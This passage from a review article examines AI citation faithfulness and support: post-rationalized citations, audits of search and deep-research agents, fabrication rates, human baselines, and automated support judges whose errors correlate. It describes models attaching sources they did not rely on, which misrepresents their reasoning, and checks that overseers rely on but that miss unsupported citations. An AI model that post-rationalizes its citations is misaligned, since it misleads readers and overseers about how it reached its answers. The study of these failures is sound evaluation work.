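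Their main example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The system retrieves one document stating that Berlin is the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife. A model that takes the answer from the first document and cites it has cited it faithfully. But a model could also produce the answer from its training, then find a document that matches and cite that, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*. If it picks the first document, the citation is correct and the output is identical to the faithful one. If it picks the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is incorrect as well as unfaithful, and a support check will catch it.

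People do something similar. Tay cites an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of authors who cite a paper have read it, and the rest probably copy the reference from other papers. Many of the copied references will still be appropriate.

Citations that a system adds after writing can also support its claims. In one test, Guan kept the rest of the system the same but assigned the citations after the text was complete. Citation precision, as scored by a separate model, fell only from 84% to 79%. The fact that a source supports a claim is therefore weak evidence that the system relied on that source to write the claim.

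This may not matter to a reader who checks the source, because a document that supports the statement is evidence for it wherever the model got the statement. Wallat and colleagues are more concerned with legal and medical questions, where the documents are complex and support is hard to check. Readers in these fields may trust a citation as a record of how the system reached its answer, which a post-rationalized citation misrepresents.

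Faithfulness also matters for the citations that nobody checks. A model that writes from memory will repeat its mistakes even when it has retrieved a document that corrects them, and may then cite whichever document looks closest. If an overseer checks a sample of citations on topics the model knows well, the cited documents may support every claim, but the overseer will learn little about topics the model remembers poorly.

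### Why a faithfulness test has to change the source

Faithful and post-rationalized citations can look identical, so reading them won't tell them apart. Because the third condition is about cause, a tester has to change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes. Wallat and colleagues propose two tests that a faithful citation should pass. If a tester alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either produce a different statement or reach the same one another way, such as from another document or from memory. If the tester adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

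Suppose a tester changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the first document and runs the question again. If the model now answers "Bonn" and cites the document, it relied on the document in the new run, and probably in the original one. If it still answers "Berlin" and cites the document, the mismatch strongly suggests that it added the citation without relying on the document's content. If it answers "Berlin" and drops the citation, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have answered from memory both times, or it may have used the document the first time and rejected it once it contained an obvious mistake.

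Wallat and colleagues ran a version of the second test on Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a document that the model had not cited for it. A bare phrase gives no reason to cite the document, so when the model sometimes cited it anyway, they took this as a sign that it was matching words. They acknowledge that the added text might also change how the model arrives at its answer, and that ruling this out would require looking at the model's internal states.

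If a system writes the whole answer before searching for sources, it is clear without a test that those sources cannot have influenced the text. Academic search tools that reject any citation outside the retrieved set guarantee only the first of the three conditions. Tay points out that a model can still cite one retrieved paper for a statement when it drew on another.

Testing the remaining systems requires the original question, the retrieved documents and the ability to run the same model again. A developer has these, but the reader of a finished report usually doesn't. One extra run is often not enough, because the output can change for reasons unrelated to the citation. After Wallat and colleagues altered the documents, the original statement reappeared in only 63–70% of the new answers. In the other answers the statement was missing, so they could not tell whether the model would have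 moved the citation.

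## What evaluations of AI citations have measured

The first evaluations of AI citations mostly counted fabrications, because early models wrote references from memory and invented many of them. According to Rao and colleagues, Walters and Wilder (2023) collected references on 42 topics and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Newer models still do badly when they work from memory. Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models for biomedical references. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of the responses were fabrications and only 31.8% were correct in every field checked.

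A system that searches before it writes has real sources available, so the main question is whether those sources support what it writes. Results vary widely between studies, partly because the systems differ and partly because evaluators count different things.

### From search engines to deep research agents

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people judge answers from four search products: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). A system that cites rarely and carefully can have high precision and low recall.

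Wu and colleagues (2025, *Nature Communications*) automated this kind of evaluation for medical questions with a pipeline called SourceCheckup. They put 800 questions to seven models and assessed about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50–90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half the responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

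*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) audited nine public systems, including deep research agents as well as search engines, using 303 questions. The results date from August 2025. A program split each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited. GPT-5 then judged whether each listed source supported each statement, making about 80,000 judgements in total.

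Citation accuracy (precision) ranged from 50.3% for Gemini's deep research agent to 79.1% for OpenAI's, which used GPT-5. With ordinary web search, GPT-5 scored 31.4%. The audit also measured the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported, whether or not the statement had a citation. This share was 12.5% for OpenAI's agent and 97.5% for Perplexity's.

Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's answers averaged about six citations, and 58% of its citations were accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support. Both figures can be right only if most of the accurate citations were for statements the judge had classed as irrelevant. OpenAI's agent scored exactly 87.5% on three measures and 12.5% on a fourth, which would be a surprising coincidence for averages over 303 questions.

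The audit also left out the roughly 15% of links that its software could not read. On 100 pairs that people also judged, GPT-5's verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.62, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. The audit is good evidence that these systems often cited sources that did not support their statements, but weaker evidence about which system was best.

### Three tests on 14 models

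Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC compared 14 models in May 2026. Each model ran as an agent with web search and wrote reports answering questions from a set of 130 research questions. A program paired each sentence with its citations and applied three yes-or-no tests. The first checked whether the link worked. For the other two, a judge model decided whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim's specific facts.

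The 11 frontier models scored above 94% on links and above 80% on relevance, but only 39–77% on support. The table shows seven of them and one open model. Its last column, calculated from the study's percentages, gives the minimum share of unsupported citations that passed the relevance test. For GPT-5.4, 93.7% of citations were relevant and 47.7% were supported, so at least 46.0% were relevant but unsupported. Since 52.3% were unsupported, at least 88% of the unsupported citations passed the relevance test.

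| Model | Link works | Relevant | Supported | Unsupported citations that passed the relevance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | at least 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | at least 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | at least 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | at least 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | at least 63% |
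| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | at least 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | at least 79% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% | at least 59% |

By the same calculation, the link test was even weaker, accepting at least 88% of the unsupported citations from each frontier model. An overseer who relied on these two tests would therefore have missed most of the citations that the support judge rejected.

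The three open models in the study produced cited reports for only 17–40% of their questions, compared with 83–100% for the frontier models, so the open models' citation scores are based on few reports.

The support figures depend on what the judge counted as a failure. A citation failed if the page contradicted the claim, did not contain it, or left the judge uncertain. Counting absent claims as failures is reasonable, because a page that doesn't contain a claim can't support it. Counting uncertain cases as failures is harsher, because the judge's uncertainty then lowers the model's score. However, the judge was lenient in passing claims that were merely consistent with the page.

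The program probably lowered the scores by applying a closing citation to all the uncited sentences before it. A page that supported only the last sentence would fail on the others, although the writer may have meant to cite it only for the last one.

Missing text could have the same effect. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, less than two printed pages, before giving it to the relevance judge. They mention this cut only for the relevance test, but if the support judge received the same shortened text, it would have rejected claims whose evidence came after the cut. A paywall or faulty extraction can also hide the relevant passage from the judge while the link appears to work.

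People reviewed only 50–100 of the support judgements to calibrate the judge. That sample is large enough to reveal a badly designed prompt but too small to show whether the judge was stricter with some models than with others.

The number of questions is also unclear. Every model's rate of successful reports is a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, which 130 questions cannot produce. Each model may have answered only 30. Even so, the gap between relevance and support is at least 18 percentage points for every frontier model and more than 40 for two of them, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. Small differences between models are much less reliable.

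### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on tool calls, such as searches, for two of the models. Support scores fell for both models as the limit rose, while scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% at every setting.

| Maximum tool calls | Support, GPT-5.4 | Support, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
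| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues report an average drop of about 42 percentage points (written as "42%"), with drops of 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model that has collected many passages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page.

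The figures for GPT-5.4 fit that account only loosely. More than half of its decline came between two and ten calls, after which its support changed fairly little up to 100 calls and then dropped sharply at 150. If overload built up steadily with every page, the decline would probably be smoother.

More searching may also have changed what the reports claimed. A model that can search only twice may write a short report that closely follows one or two web pages, while a model with 150 calls can make more claims and more specific ones. The experiment limited the searching but did not hold the number or difficulty of the claims constant. It therefore shows that reports based on more searching had worse citations, but not that the extra reading confused the model.

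The samples may also have been small. With ten calls, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.3% on links and 74.4% on support, which matches 36 and 29 out of 39 citations. Its 80.0% on support with two calls could come from as few as five citations. If the samples were that small, much of Claude's decline could be chance. GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17% is too large to be chance.

The most useful result for an overseer is that the low-effort checks did not detect the decline. GPT-5.4's links worked 99.2% of the time in the setting where only one citation in six had support.

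### Biomedical agents

Jeong audited citations to scientific records rather than to web pages. Three open-weight agents, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, answered unsolved biomedical questions with access to ten research databases and other tools. About 35 of their 4,863 citations (0.7%) led to no record. An earlier count was more than ten times too high because the program treated temporary refusals from the databases as missing records.

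Two judge models then rated whether each real record supported the claim fully, partly or not at all, based on its title and abstract. The main judge was GLM-5.1, which was also one of the agents, and the second was Claude Opus 4.7. The table's columns for full and partial support show GLM-5.1's ratings.

| Agent | No support (Claude Opus 4.7) | No support (GLM-5.1) | Partial support | Full support | Citations to real records |
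|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 7.6% | 13.1% | 45.8% | 41.2% | 3,342 |
| Qwen3.6 | 13.0% | 20.2% | 49.9% | 29.8% | 1,210 |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.9% | 56.7% | 39.2% | 4.1% | 97 |
| All | 10.6% | 15.9% | 46.7% | 37.4% | 4,649 |

An existence check would have caught the 35 fabricated citations but missed the unsupported ones, which cited the wrong paper. There were roughly 500 to 740 of those, depending on the judge, so the check would have found only about 5–7% of the two kinds of error combined.

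The overall rates mostly reflect DeepSeek-V4, which wrote nearly three quarters of the citations. Weighting each agent equally gives a rate of about 30% under the main judge, although GLM-5.1's small sample pulls that average up. As a judge, GLM-5.1 rated its own citations the worst of the three agents', so there is no sign that it favoured itself.

The share of unsupported citations depends heavily on how the large group with partial support is counted. When Jeong had 25 of these citations judged again under a strict yes-or-no rule, 10 failed. Jeong estimates that applying that proportion to the whole group would raise the unsupported share to about 25%. Judging from abstracts could also have caused valid citations to be rejected, but a second round using full texts found 16.1% of 149 citations unsupported, so relying on abstracts alone probably doesn't explain the main result.

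The human evidence is limited. The non-expert who caught the ophthalmology paper read 50 citations, weighted towards those that the models had rejected or disagreed about. The reader rejected 6 of them, GLM-5.1 rejected 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 11. Agreement with the reader, measured by kappa, was 0.29 for GLM-5.1 and 0.51 for Claude, compared with 0.755 between the two models on a larger sample. The models may have been too strict, or the reader may have accepted papers on the right topic that did not establish the claim.

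Jeong compared 879 answers and found that those with a citation to the wrong paper did about as well as the others on a separate test of whether the answer cited real evidence for its key claims. Most of the answers that passed this test despite citing the wrong paper also contained a good citation. An overseer therefore could not have found the wrong citations by picking out the answers that did poorly on the test.

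The benchmark's reference answers had worse citations than the agents' answers did. Jeong had a language model write the reference answers to help draft the grading criteria. Nearly all of their PubMed IDs were real, but in a sample of roughly 360, about 74% of the cited papers did not support the claim. A second judge found almost the same rate on part of that sample. Jeong therefore did not grade the agents against these citations.

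### The 54% figure for mathematics

Jeong contrasts the 0.7% fabrication rate with mathematical writing, where Jeong says almost 54% of references were fabricated. That figure comes from *ResearchMath-14K* (Son and colleagues, 2026), a collection of open mathematical problems, but it is a share of responses, not references. Eight open-weight models each attempted 90 problems, and 389 of the 720 responses (54.0%) contained at least one fake reference. Of the 19,864 references in those responses, 17.6% were fake, according to an AI agent that searched the web for each one.

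The two figures can differ widely when responses contain many references. If a response has 20 references and each has a 4% chance of being fake, the chance that at least one is fake is about 56%. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the eight models, averaged 57.8 references per response.

The correction lowers the figure for mathematics from 54% to 17.6%, which is still well above the 0.7% for biomedicine. This gap doesn't show that mathematics produces more fabrication than medicine, because the models tested on mathematics had no internet access, while Jeong's agents could look papers up. Topaz and colleagues found that recent models working on biomedical references fabricated more than a third of their responses, which suggests that access to a database matters more than the subject.

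Son and colleagues also paired each newer model with an older one from the same family. The newer models gave 5.0 times as many fake references per response because they gave 5.6 times as many references in total. The share of references that were fake fell slightly overall, from about 19% in the older models to 17% in the newer ones. It rose in the DeepSeek and Kimi pairs, hardly changed in one Qwen pair and fell in the other.

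The prompt also affects how often a model fabricates citations. In a separate test with 500 problems, Son and colleagues told a Qwen model to attempt each problem itself and state which steps it could not resolve. The share of responses with fabricated citations fell from 38% to 7%.

### How often human authors misquote

AI citations may have a high error rate and still be no worse than those in ordinary papers. The best human baseline comes from medicine, where Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies covering 32,074 "quotations", their term for any use of a source to back a statement. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations contained an error (95% confidence interval 14.1–20.0%). Major errors, which seriously misrepresent the source, occurred in 8.0% of quotations, and minor errors in 7.8%.

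The rate has not improved since research on it began in the 1980s. It also varies so much that Baethge and Jergas calculate a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Journals with higher impact factors tended to have fewer errors, but the correlation was weak.

The measured error rate also depends on the denominator. An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total rate of quotation errors at 25.4%. Some of the studies it covered had counted references rather than quotations, although authors often cite one reference several times. Baethge and Jergas later estimated the missing quotation counts and got a rate of 17.0% for the same 28 studies.

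The human rate for major errors, 8.0%, is a fairer comparison for Jeong's figures than the human total of 16.9%. The total includes small slips in numbers and citations to a review for somebody else's result, while Jeong counted only sources that gave the claim no support. By this comparison, the biomedical agents did somewhat worse than human authors, with 15.9% of citations unsupported according to Jeong's main judge and 10.6% according to another.

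The deep research agents that Onweller and colleagues tested did much worse, with 23–61% of frontier models' citations failing the support test. Part of the gap may come from the test, which would also mark many human authors down for uncertain verdicts and for citations that cover several sentences. None of these studies made a sound comparison, which would use the same judge to assess human papers and AI reports on the same questions.

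### Several causes would give the same figures

These evaluations cover finished systems at one point in time, and the pattern they found has more than one possible explanation. Working links may be common because the search tool supplies the address and the model only has to copy it, while no tool guarantees that the page supports the sentence.

Citing a page that supports a claim is also harder than linking to a relevant one. A model can pick a relevant page from its title, but to cite it accurately, it has to keep track of what the page reports and any limits on the finding. A system could therefore score high on links and low on support even if its developer had never used a citation check in training. Training that rewarded working links but ignored support could produce the same scores.

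Comparing models cannot show which explanation is right. Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher on support than GPT-5.4 in the PwC study, but the two differ in training data, size, search behaviour and the number of claims they make. Onweller and colleagues suggest that citing more lowers accuracy, because OpenAI's models cited most and had lower support scores than Anthropic's. But the comparison included only three major companies, and many other differences between them could explain the result. Separating the causes would require testing one model before and after a known change in training, with the same questions, sources and judge.

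Onweller et al. and Jeong tested whether models' citations supported the claims they were cited for, but only for models released by June 2026, so their percentages may not hold for models released later that year. The evaluations also can't be combined to show a trend, because each used its own questions and its own definition of failure.

### Whether the model used the source

Fewer studies have measured faithfulness. Wallat and colleagues planted phrases from Command R+'s answers in other documents. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the answer already cited it for something else.

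Their abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which is easy to misread. The figure is the rate at which a planted phrase attracted a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that the model added after deciding on its answer. It also covers only runs in which the original phrase appeared again. Across all runs, the rate would be roughly 36–40%.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They added a control, which runs the same documents without the planted words, and defined the effect as the difference between two rates:

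effect = P(cites the document | words planted) − P(cites the document | no words planted)

In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in a Batman film. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still among its documents.

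The control mattered most for documents that the answer already cited for another sentence. When any citation of such a document counted, the citation rate was 100% without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen documents that the answer cited, and 79–90% with the planted words. Without the control, the second figure would have looked like a very large effect of the planting. Counting only citations attached to the matching claim removed this problem.

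For relevant but uncited documents, the effect was 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These rates are well below the 57% for Command R+. The two experiments used different models and prompts and counted the results differently, so it isn't clear which difference contributes most to the gap. The rates also vary between question sets, so a faithfulness rate from one set should not be treated as a model's general rate.

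Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, using RLVR that mainly rewarded correct final answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3.0 points worse on the web questions. The experiment could probably have detected a change of about seven points, but not one of two or three. It also gave the agents fixed documents and did not let them search, although they had been trained to search.

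The model might instead have been clumsily following the prompt, which told it to answer only from the documents, when it cited the altered document. After the planting, that document did contain some of the claim's words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility and have not checked by hand how often it applies.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model instead of relying on its output. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document. After the answer, the model had to choose between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop. The researchers copied internal values from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measured how far the choice moved:

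score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

Each term measures the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. They copied values from the relevant run into the unrelated one. A score of 1 meant the copied values fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 meant the values had no effect.

In one example, the question asked for the capital of Uganda, and the relevant document stated that it is Kampala. Changing the model's internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question's wording was the same in both runs. The values at the answer had less influence than van Dort and Heuss expected of a model that cites a document because it took the answer from there. They conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names between the question and the document.

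This conclusion is less certain than it sounds because the unrelated documents were about other subjects, so the matching name appeared in all the relevant documents and only in those. A document that mentioned Uganda without giving its capital would test whether the name alone is enough, much as the nightlife document did in the Berlin example.

Van Dort and Heuss also strengthened the parts of the model that promoted citing. A 20% increase restored more than 90% of the missing citations in a set of simple questions where the model should have cited the document. Across the full set, the change produced more correct citations but slightly more citations of irrelevant documents. A developer could therefore make a model cite more often without making it rely more on its sources.

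## Automated judges of whether a source supports a claim

Onweller et al. and Jeong both relied on *support judges*, models that read a claim and its source and decide whether the source supports the claim. Any systematic error in these judges carries over into the studies' results.

### From text to verdict

A program splits the text into claims, pairs each claim with its citation and fetches the source. If the source is long, the program may pick out a passage. A model then compares the claim with the source or the chosen passage.

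Some pipelines use an *entailment model*, which is trained only to decide whether one text follows from another. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested one called MiniCheck, which has 7 billion parameters and learned the task from about 35,000 examples. Other pipelines give a general language model written instructions. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) instructed each judge to check whether the claim's facts, numbers and dates appear in the source, whether they match, and whether anything contradicts them. The judge returns a 1 or a 0 with a short explanation. A claim gets a 0 if the source contradicts it or never mentions it.

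Errors can enter at each step. A sentence may lose its meaning when the program takes it out of the text. Seo and colleagues give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", where "this" has no clear referent. They had a language model screen examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks for such statements, and it removed about 42% of the examples. The program may also drop a claim, which then goes unchecked. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-written legal answers, annotators with legal training judged only the claims that the tool had extracted, so their test could not reveal any it had dropped.

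A judge may receive the wrong text. Paywalls, shortened pages and rules about which passages to read can all make a good citation look unsupported. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) saved effort by having people and GPT-4o judge only the first passage cited for each sentence. Under this rule, a sentence that combines facts from two passages may look partly unsupported even if the two together support it fully.

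A judge may also decide from memory. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave open models 300 real-world claims, each with a packet of evidence. When the packets contained only unrelated passages, the models still reached a verdict on 7–14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, but not because of the passages. Similarly, a judge that remembers the vaccine's 91% efficacy might accept a paper that doesn't report it.

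### Accuracy on benchmarks

On AttributionBench, a 2024 test of whether sources support statements, a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached a macro-F1 of only 80%, according to Onweller and colleagues. (F1 penalizes both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, and macro-F1 averages it over the "supported" and "unsupported" classes.) A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 86% on Seo and colleagues' cleaned-up set with no worked examples in its prompt. Adding nine examples raised the scores of 11 of the 12 language models they tested.

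Leung and colleagues tested eight judges from 2025 and 2026 on a harder set. They took a long report on 25 topics, from calculus to penguins, and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. This gave 624 pairs of claims and sources, of which only 18.4% were supported. They scored the judges with

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of supported citations that the judge accepted, FP the unsupported ones it accepted, and FN the supported ones it rejected. The scores ran from 0.65 to 0.75, and their confidence intervals all overlapped.

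Judges with similar scores made very different errors. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.67 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.65. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted 82% of the supported citations and 14% of the unsupported ones, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted 53% and 2%.

This difference affects how to read an evaluation. If a share *s* of an agent's citations have support, and the judge accepts a share *g* of the supported citations and *b* of the unsupported ones, the evaluation will report

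p = s·g + (1 − s)·b

Onweller and colleagues reported 47.7% support for GPT-5.4. The true figure would be about 50% if their judge had GPT-5.4-mini's acceptance rates, and about 90% if it had GPT-OSS-120B's. These rates come from one document full of planted errors and won't carry over exactly to ordinary reports, but the gap between the two estimates shows that a support percentage means little without the judge's acceptance rates.

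Legal citations allow a finer test because lawyers often cite an exact page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations from US court opinions. Some alterations substituted an unrelated case, some substituted another case cited in the same opinion, and some changed only the page number. When a citation gave a page, the judge was given only that page, so it didn't have to search a long document. The table shows the results for five of the 14 model configurations, converted into acceptance rates.

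| Judge | Unrelated case | Case from the same opinion | Right case, wrong page | Correct citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 18.8% | 63.5% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 7.0% | 55.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 11.5% | 43.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 0.2% | 9.7% | 40.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 8.4% | 39.4% | 65.1% |

The judges almost never accepted an unrelated case, but they accepted 39–64% of the wrong pages. Legal analysts agreed with only 84–88% of the test's labels, so some of those pages may have supported the claim by chance, but the other 12–16% of labels are too few to explain the whole gap.

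Verma also read the explanations that GPT-5 gave when it accepted a wrong page. In about two thirds of them, GPT-5 claimed that the page expressly stated something it did not. For example, it attributed a sentence about reading statements in context to a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a word-for-word quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quotation was not on the page. A program that searched the page for the quoted words would have caught most of these with very little computation.

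Stricter instructions helped the judges catch more bad citations but also made them reject more good ones. When Verma told GPT-5 to check the page for the specific claim and any quoted words, it caught 69% of the wrong pages instead of 56%, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 17%.

Leung and colleagues' judges did much better on planted errors, catching about 86% of even the subtlest ones. Most of those errors changed the claim so that it conflicted with the source, for example by calling a Taylor series a finite sum. Verma instead left the claim unchanged and removed the page that supported it. Judges may notice a contradiction more easily than missing support, which would be a serious weakness for citation checking because a misattributed claim is often true.

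### Partial support and disputed labels

Judges are least reliable when a source supports only part of a claim. The organisers of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems, had people label 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages as full, partial or no support. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the same label as the human for 56% of the pairs. By their counts, the human assessor agreed with 76% of GPT-4o's "no support" verdicts and 66% of its "full support" verdicts, but only 33% of its "partial support" verdicts. For another 42% of the "partial support" verdicts, the assessor found no support. GPT-4o sometimes chose "partial support" when a passage was on the right theme but supported nothing in the sentence.

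The assessors' judgments were not fully reliable either. Another person reread 537 of the disputed pairs and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor only about a third of the time. Some assessors had overlooked a sentence in the middle of a passage, and others seemed to have relied on what they already knew.

More detailed labels don't necessarily help. The tool in *GANDR* sorted legal claims into supported, partly supported, unsupported and miscited, and its labels matched the annotators' only 45.8% of the time. Often the tool and the annotators agreed that a claim lacked full support but chose different labels. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, found much higher agreement with three labels. It paired each claim with a word-for-word quotation, and on 70 pairs the judge agreed with one annotator 91% of the time and with the other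 89%. A short quotation probably leaves less to interpret than a legal source does.

Some labels are disputed because the claim can be read in more than one way. In one example from Seo and colleagues, the claim mentions the "Red Devils", while the document mentions only "United". A reader who knows that both are names for Manchester United will accept the claim, but another reader may not. Seo and colleagues found that 159 (9.1%) of the 1,749 benchmark examples left after screening were ambiguous and 117 (6.7%) were mislabelled. These are minimum figures because people inspected only the 344 examples where a model had plausibly disagreed with the label.

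Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth among nine judges, behind three larger reasoning models it had originally outranked. Someone choosing a judge from the original ranking would have preferred MiniCheck to those models partly because it agreed with faulty or debatable labels.

Labels can also favour a judge that helped to produce them. Six models proposed the labels for Leung and colleagues' benchmark, and a person reviewed all the labels and settled the models' disagreements. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score for support, was one of the six, so it had an advantage wherever all six agreed. On the disputed cases, its F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.67, while GPT-5.4-mini, which was not one of the six, came first with 0.78.

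### Errors that judges share

An overseer who distrusts one judge may add a second and accept a citation only if both do. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of unsupported citations. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If the judges err on the same citations, both will accept 20%, and the second judge adds nothing. For cases in between, the share that both accept is

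e² + ρ·e·(1 − e)

where *e* is each judge's error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. When picking the better of two answers, each model was right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, even though the models come from three different companies. If the errors of the two judges in the example had a correlation of 0.56, 13% of the unsupported citations would pass both.

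The errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, so mixing them gave more independent evidence. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, and a mixed panel of 11 was slightly less accurate than the three frontier models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern when models judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task closer to citation checking. The errors of nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39. Their combined votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes, according to a standard formula for correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

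Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous questions, since Kohli deliberately included many that people disagreed on. But adjusting for that disagreement explained only about 7% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy on the main dataset.

A judge may also share errors with the model that wrote the text. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. Even after the researchers controlled for how lenient each judge was and how easy each error was to accept, the models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that judges accepted more of a model's wrong solutions the more closely their own answers resembled that model's, even when the two models came from different families. A judge can therefore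 accept more errors from a similar model than its average acceptance rate suggests.

This effect could occur in citations when a model states a fact from memory and attaches a source that doesn't contain it. A judge trained on much of the same text may recognise the fact and accept the citation.

Using a judge from a different model family doesn't always help. Pavlíček and colleagues had some models propose findings and another model audit them. Replacing the auditor with a larger model, or with one from a different family, didn't make the verdicts more accurate or more independent of a separate judge.

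Judges that share no training can still make the same error if they rely on the same faulty information. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a test of whether judges notice that a newer document has replaced the cited one. The judges did well when they had a complete record of replacements. When the researchers removed entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had with the texts alone, and they usually didn't mention a problem.

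Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider what such shared errors could do to an economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. As this gap widens, AI systems can do more work than people can afford to check. The share people can afford to check is the *verifiable share*. Firms still have reason to use the unchecked work, because they keep the gains while others bear part of the risk.

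Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the checkers have correlated blind spots. In the example with two judges, a firm that assumed their errors were independent would expect 4% of unsupported citations to get through, when the real figure could be as high as 20%. The firm would then overestimate its verifiable share and use more AI work than it could vouch for. The measured correlations suggest that this danger is real but that a second judge still has some value, since letting 13% through is better than letting 20% through.

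### What a judge can stand in for

Automated judges cost much less than people. Seo and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes for each example they reviewed, whereas a call to a model costs cents, so an overseer can afford to run a judge on every citation. In Leung and colleagues' test, price did not predict how well a judge did, even though the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

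Judges can also match people when the question is precise. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether research reports met specific written requirements. Measured against the same final labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7 out of 100 and human annotators averaged 94.5. But Peng and colleagues had first removed requirements that were ambiguous or needed outside information, and the judges did not compare the reports with their sources.

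Setting the criteria in advance also makes judges more consistent. When Jeong replaced general quality scores for answers with a checklist written beforehand for each question, the correlation between judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82. However, judges with the same blind spots could agree just as closely and be wrong.

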